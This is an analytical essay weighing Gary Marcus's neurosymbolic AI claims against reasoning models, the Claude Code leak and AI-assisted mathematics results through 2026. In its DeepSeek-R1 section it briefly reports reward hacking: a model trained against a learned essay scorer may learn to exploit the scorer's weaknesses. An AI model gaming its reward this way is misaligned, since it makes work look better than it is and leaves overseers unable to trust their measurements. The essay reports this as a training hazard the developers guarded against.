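Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from axioms, definitions and theorems already proved. An LLM working with Lean writes all or part of a proof. If the proof fails, Lean returns an error message, often with a list of what remains to be proved, and the LLM revises its attempt. AlphaProof combined a language model with a search through possible Lean proofs.

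This design gives the strongest guarantee of the four. Whatever mistakes the LLM made along the way, a proof that the kernel accepts proves the formal statement, barring a bug in the kernel or a bad axiom. The LLM may still fail to find a proof, and the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. Someone who forgets this may state a different theorem from the one they intended, and the kernel will accept a valid proof of it.

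### Comparisons with neural systems

The 2026 study that Marcus has promoted most uses the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles in Apple's tests of other companies' reasoning models. Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang, Hong Lu and Matthias Scheutz, of Tufts University, tested vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They compared these with a hybrid that used a neural network to recognise patterns and a symbolic planner to choose moves. Marcus reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, against 34% for the best VLA. It also succeeded 78% of the time on a four-block version it had not seen before, which neither VLA could complete. The hybrid used nearly a hundred times less energy.

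These are large differences, but the Tower of Hanoi is close to ideal for a symbolic planner because a few exact rules describe the whole puzzle. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was "purpose-built" and says he would like a general system that works out what each task needs.

Hybrids have also done better on less tidy tasks. *NS-VLA* (2026) describes a robot controller that breaks instructions into symbolic steps. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts to pick, move and place objects, compared with 40 for a neural controller. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that small open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, substantially outperformed larger ones at long household-style tasks when a planner enforced explicit rules about which actions were possible. Both results show that symbolic structure can help a particular neural system, but they leave open whether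 a better one would still need it.

At the other extreme, AlexNot is a program with no neural network. Case and Danger tested it on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-2 in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance. AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles, at about $0.000035 each.

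AlexNot scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard when combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the previous year's contest. Case and Danger conclude that the combination beats either system alone. But the two figures come from different sets of puzzles, so the gap between them does not measure what either system contributed. Measuring that would require separate scores for NVARC and AlexNot on the leaderboard's puzzles. The low cost is more impressive than the score, because large commercial models have scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2 but cost vastly more per puzzle.

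### Does Claude Code vindicate Marcus?

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update included a file meant for internal debugging. The leak exposed the harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, but not the model itself.

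In April, Marcus called the code a "massive vindication" in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. His main evidence was the file print.ts, which he described as a 3,167-line "kernel" at the centre of the system. He wrote that it did pattern matching in the style of classical symbolic AI, with 486 branch points (places where the program chooses between paths) and 12 levels of nesting.

The article he drew on, Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, describes the 3,167 lines in more mundane terms, as a single function within print.ts that runs the agent's main loop and also handles user interruptions, usage limits, logins to Amazon's cloud service, plugins and switching between models. The pattern matching the article mentions is in a different file and looks for swear words to detect frustrated users. The article presents the function's length and nesting as bad engineering, and a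 programmer it cites thought the function should be eight to ten separate modules. Marcus agrees in a footnote that the symbolic code "is a mess".

Nothing in that list helps Claude Code reason about a program. Anthropic's documentation describes a main loop in which the model calls a tool, such as a command that runs some tests, and the software runs the tool and returns the result. The loop continues until the model stops calling tools, so the LLM mostly determines what happens next. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines an agent harness as having this kind of loop, tools, control over what the model sees, and safeguards such as asking before a destructive action. A harness can have all four without any stored knowledge of the world or rules of inference.

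Many programmers objected that Marcus had lowered his standard. If usage limits and login code make a system neurosymbolic, then every earlier chatbot with a login page was neurosymbolic too. Marcus himself pointed out in a 2020 essay that symbolic programs specify and run virtually all neural networks, so on the loosest definition even GPT-3 was a hybrid.

A better argument for Marcus is that Claude Code can edit a program, run its tests, read the failures and try again. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, lists a built-in sub-agent for running tests. This cycle is the LLM-Modulo loop, with tests as the verifier. Kambhampati and colleagues noted in 2024 that automated programming relied on this approach. The symbolic part here can reject a wrong answer, which login code cannot do. Tests give a weaker guarantee than Lean because they cover only the cases somebody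 thought of, and the LLM may have written them itself.

Marcus came closer to this argument in a post on X that cited Claude Code's "53 symbolic tools" and its 500,000 lines of symbolic code. The tools are the relevant part, because a line count does not distinguish code that checks the model's work from code that draws the screen.

Marcus told people who accused him of changing his position that he had said "completely explicitly" in 2018 and 2022 that deep learning would need supplementing. He is right, and anyone who thinks he wanted to abandon neural networks has misread him. But his reply doesn't settle whether a harness is the supplement he had called for. He considers it only a beginning, and writes in the April essay that the first of his four steps has happened and the other three are still to come.

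Marcus also claimed that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. Testing that would require changing the software while keeping the model fixed, and then doing the reverse. He cited no such test, and his own praise is evidence against the claim. He singled out "version 4.6" of Claude Code as impressive, but 4.6 is the version number of the Claude model. *Inside Claude Code* gives the leaked software's version as 2.1.88. If the new model made the difference he noticed, much of the improvement came from the neural part.

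### What other advocates of hybrids think

Kambhampati agrees with Marcus that LLMs need outside verifiers, but he is stricter about what counts as neuro-symbolic. He and his colleagues complained in 2024 that some people gave that "undeserved badge" to systems in which an LLM merely translates a problem and hands it to a solver. They wanted information to flow both ways, as it does when Claude Code responds to a failed test. They also warned against confusing acting with planning, since being able to call a tool doesn't ensure that a series of calls will reach the goal.

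Vaishak Belle, of the University of Edinburgh, takes a more inclusive view. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call the field a "broad church" and argue that its methods are the most promising route to AI that combines pattern recognition with robust reasoning. This breadth helps recruit allies, but it makes the claim that "neurosymbolic AI won" hard to test, because almost any successful system will contain something that counts as neurosymbolic.

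Ernest Davis, who wrote the 2019 book *Rebooting AI* with Marcus, is closest to him. The two argued that trustworthy AI needs "deep understanding", the ability to look at any scenario and answer who, what, where, when, why and how. They also called for major advances in software engineering, and Marcus cites that argument when he criticises Claude Code's tangled source code.

### Sutton's and LeCun's objections

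Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods exploiting growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He still thinks so, and Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake".

Marcus answered in 2020 that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, were closed problems, whereas common sense is open-ended. That reply is weaker now, because LLMs have since made their greatest advances on open-ended language tasks. A better answer is that symbolic does not mean hand-crafted. AlphaGo's search is symbolic, and it is the kind of method Sutton recommends because it improves with more computing power. Lean's kernel contains no tricks for finding proofs. Sutton's objection applies much more strongly to planners built for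 a single puzzle, and to the large store of common-sense knowledge in Marcus's second step if people have to write it.

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, objected that logical reasoning is "discrete and non differentiable" and therefore incompatible with gradient-based learning. Networks learn by gradient descent, which makes small changes to the weights based on how much each change would improve the result. But a proof is either valid or invalid, with no degrees in between.

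This is an obstacle to training a network and a logic program as one system, but none of the four designs above requires that. In each, the network can learn separately, and the symbolic program only has to return a result. Reinforcement learning can even use a verifier's pass or fail as its reward.

Artur d'Avila Garcez, who wrote a 2009 book with Luís Lamb and Dov Gabbay that Marcus calls foundational, has worked on the harder problem of putting logic inside the network. With Luciano Serafini, he developed logic tensor networks, which give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Small changes to the weights can then make a statement slightly more true, so gradient descent can train the network. However, a conclusion with a truth value of 0.97 lacks the guarantee of a proof that Lean has checked.

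## Marcus's responses to reasoning models, from o1 to late 2026

Developers can use verifiers to train an LLM as well as to check its output. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this kind of training widely known, and Marcus has been responding to its successors since. His best prediction about them depends on how the training works.

### Learning from answers a program can mark

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek gave an ordinary LLM problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, and a program marked them by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code on test cases. Training then adjusted the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

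"Better" here means better than the average attempt at the same problem. Each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all the rewards in the group. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and the two correct ones earn 1 point each while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. So a rare success gets a strong push. If seven of the eight had been correct, each would have received only +0.38.

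If all eight attempts are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore depends on the original LLM sometimes solving hard problems.

DeepSeek used 16 attempts per problem. R1-Zero, a version trained only in this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its chains of thought grew longer during training, and it increasingly went back over its own steps, although nobody had given it worked examples of this.

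Programs can't mark essays as reliably as sums. Developers can train a second neural network to score essays, but Guo and colleagues found that the model being trained may learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. They therefore used such scores only in the last 400 steps of R1's training. The benefits of training on reasoning can also be uneven. In their results, one round of it raised an intermediate version's AIME score from 59% to 74%, but the model's score rose by about 6 points on one of two tests of general helpfulness and fell by about 4 on the other.

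Marcus says he predicted this pattern in 2024. In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, written that December, he expected OpenAI's o3 to do well where developers could create large numbers of practice problems in advance, and perhaps not elsewhere. By November 2026 he described the prediction as being about "verifiable" domains. These are different criteria, but mathematics and code meet both, because developers can produce endless problems and easily check the answers.

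The program that marked R1's answers during training was symbolic, so Marcus can fairly say that symbols helped to produce R1. But the finished model was a pure LLM that couldn't even use a calculator, and it reasoned much better than the LLM DeepSeek had started with.

### From o1 to GPT-5

Marcus first responded to o1 with a hurried post repeating his warning that LLMs are not AGI. He soon added that o1 seemed to depend heavily on synthetic data (computer-generated training material), which may be easier to produce for some parts of mathematics than for other subjects. His evidence was mainly that o1 did best in those areas. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had tried o1 on research problems, compared the experience to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" in remarks that the programmer Willison (2024) reposted. With many hints, o1 could reach a correct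 solution, but it did not come up with the key ideas. Marcus's caution was reasonable for o1, but it was little guide to how soon a successor might come up with such ideas.

OpenAI demonstrated o3 that December. The model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the coloured-grid puzzles that AlexNot later attempted, and 87.5% with far more computing power. François Chollet, who created the test, called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Marcus objected that outsiders could not yet try o3, and that the demonstration covered only mathematics, coding and puzzles. In a follow-up, *o3 "ARC AGI" postmortem megathread*, he pointed out that OpenAI had trained o3 on public examples of the puzzles. He wanted to see how a version without that training would score, which would have allowed a fairer comparison with people.

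Results over the next few months largely favored Marcus. In April 2025 the ARC Prize team, which runs the test, tried the released o3 at its highest setting. Marcus reported in *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate* that fewer than half of the tasks returned any result before the team had spent its budget of more than $50,000. The timeouts show that customers could not get the same performance as in December, though not that the December score was false. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, o3 at its medium setting scored about 3%, against an average of 60% for people.

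Marcus also noted that the models of the time struggled with brand-new problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. This fitted his explanation in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, where he called LLMs "regurgitation-with-minor-changes machines" that do well close to their training data but often fail when a problem differs subtly from it.

Evidence against that explanation came in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Each model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean, so Marcus's earlier complaint about AlphaProof's translated problems did not apply. The problems were new but resembled past ones in style, so the models had plenty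 of relevant practice. Still, a full proof of an unfamiliar statement requires much more than minor changes to a remembered text.

DeepSeek-R1 had come out in January 2025, between o3's demonstration and its release. Marcus responded with a post titled *DeepSeek r1 is not smarter than earlier models, just trained more cheaply*, in which he added that R1 solved neither hallucination (confidently stating things that are false) nor unreliability. The post was only a few lines long and cited no tests. His judgement was fair if he meant that R1 was no better than o1, but he overlooked the importance of DeepSeek publishing a method that made an ordinary LLM much better at mathematics.

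OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after months of extravagant promises, and many users were disappointed. In *GPT-5 hot take*, Marcus wrote that it was "obviously not AGI" and not the leap people had expected. His longer essay, *GPT-5*, reported that the model still broke the rules of chess, failed on images that require an understanding of how parts fit together, and did worse than xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2. He also admitted that the model got several of his first questions right, and that he had been wrong to expect OpenAI to save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable.

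These examples supported his claim that GPT-5 was an incremental advance. He also made the broader claim that it failed for the reason he had identified in 1998, relying on the Arizona State study of chain of thought. He wrote that the study had found the same weakness "even in the latest, greatest models", but Zhao and colleagues had mostly tested small models of their own and had not tested GPT-5. Marcus concluded that developers would keep missing their targets because the failure was "principled". The following year's results make that hard to believe, at least for mathematics.

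### GPT-6 Astra's written world models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 63%, or 99% with a different harness, and did better than people on 96% of the levels. While playing, it wrote itself compact notes, which in one game recorded the current level, the direction a central hub was facing, the lengths of the moving parts and what each control did.

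In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build and use symbolic world models. He has a point, because during some of its most impressive work Astra kept the kind of record he had called for in 2020.

But he had also expected developers to build symbolic machinery alongside the neural network, and Astra seems to have invented its notation as it went along. If so, an LLM can learn to do part of what he wanted a separate system to do. Marcus acknowledged that nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how Astra worked. He called the robustness of its world models "THE key question", and suspected that Astra would again do best in verifiable domains.

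The jump from 63% to 99% is better evidence for Marcus's position than anything he cited about Claude Code, because here the model stayed the same while the harness, the software around it, changed. But the jump doesn't show that the harness contributed any reasoning, since a harness can raise a score just by preserving a model's notes from one move to the next.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

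On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% were full solutions and 27% solved special cases. The average result took about three hours of the computing available to an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscriber. Only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples, which refute a general claim with a single case. Most of the rest were general proofs, which cover infinitely many cases.

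The next day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system might be a step toward AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had not described its method, training or failure rate. The complaint was fair, and the secrecy makes it hard to know how far the method would work outside mathematics.

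Some of the missing facts have since come out. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so it reported progress on roughly one in eleven. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, together less than 5% of the total. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's account as summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, so a final check by Lean cannot explain all of them, although OpenAI may have used Lean in training.

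Later that month AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in computer science on which many other results depended. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts, and the hypothesis held that any method needs time that grows exponentially with n. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the company's algorithm with no human input.

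This is stronger evidence against Marcus than a high test score. The training data contained no solution to remember, and the algorithm works for every n. Nobody supplied the strategy, as people had when an LLM solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi. The result fits his prediction about verifiable domains, since other researchers can check a proof. But the Claude model had to come up with the key idea, which Tao had found o1 unable to do two years earlier.

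In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, and the Lean community verified it the next day.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and Marcus thought that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over many years and that has no equivalent in medicine or business. He compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which he described as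 brute force that did not generalise to much else.

Marcus is right about the guidance, and right that Lean and mathlib make mathematics unusual. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the Claude models also write software and answer questions about almost anything.

Marcus also described the proof as 250,000 pages long and "hardly elegant". The number came from Alpöge's announcement, but the day after Marcus's post, Alpöge said the number had been a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The original length is therefore a poor guide to how long the proof needs to be.

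Marcus also doubted that the result was useful and said he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in it. Two days after its release, it was too early to tell. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) had already answered a similar objection to OpenAI's October results. He knew of no direct practical use for those results but expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

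### Work that no program can mark

The best recent evidence for Marcus comes from the research group Epoch AI. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model completed any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

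The kinds of mistake matter more than the averages. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people. A model that cannot tell good work from bad is like an LLM without a verifier, and nobody has a verifier for these tasks.

The test is limited evidence of a general weakness. It covers one organisation's work and sets a demanding standard, and the average was still 82%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The October mathematics also came from unreleased models, so part of the contrast may come from comparing stronger models with weaker ones. Even so, the pattern is close to what Marcus predicted in 2024. It supports him much better than his argument in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), where he treated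 companies' poor returns on AI as a sign of unreliability. Returns also depend on prices and on how well companies use the technology.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus's predictions have often been too loose to settle. The exception is a bet he made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks:

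1. Follow a new film, then explain its plot and characters without making anything up.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without obvious invented facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert.
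7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Ten entirely separate systems would not count, and each task should use no more than about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A panel of judges will decide.

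In *Review of past predictions* (2025), Marcus predicted with high confidence that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. In September 2026 he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them.

That now looks doubtful for task 10. The same month, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. In October, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents directed by its staff had written a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the agents found errors in it, most of them minor.

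Both proofs are far harder to convert than an ordinary paper. But the terms require success on all 20 papers, from different areas of mathematics, so neither project completes the task by itself. The judges would also have to compare each conversion with its original, because a system can prove the right theorem without converting the original argument. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with one of OpenAI's results does not correspond to the written proof. Still, AI probably has the ability that task 10 was meant to test, and a trial on 20 papers could settle the matter well before the deadline.

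Two other tasks are closer to being achieved than Marcus's remark suggests. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are directly relevant to task 4, though the benchmark's games are much simpler than most commercial ones. The 3-SAT algorithm is a candidate for task 9 if the judges accept a discovery in theoretical computer science. The Riemann proof is not a candidate because Alpöge guided it for months.

Marcus seems safer on the writing tasks. Mowshowitz, who follows new models closely and is far more impressed by them than Marcus is, wrote in November 2026 that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. DeepSeek had named writing as an example of a task without a dependable reward. Brundage could lose both the books and the screenplays and still win the bet, but only if he won all eight of the other tasks.
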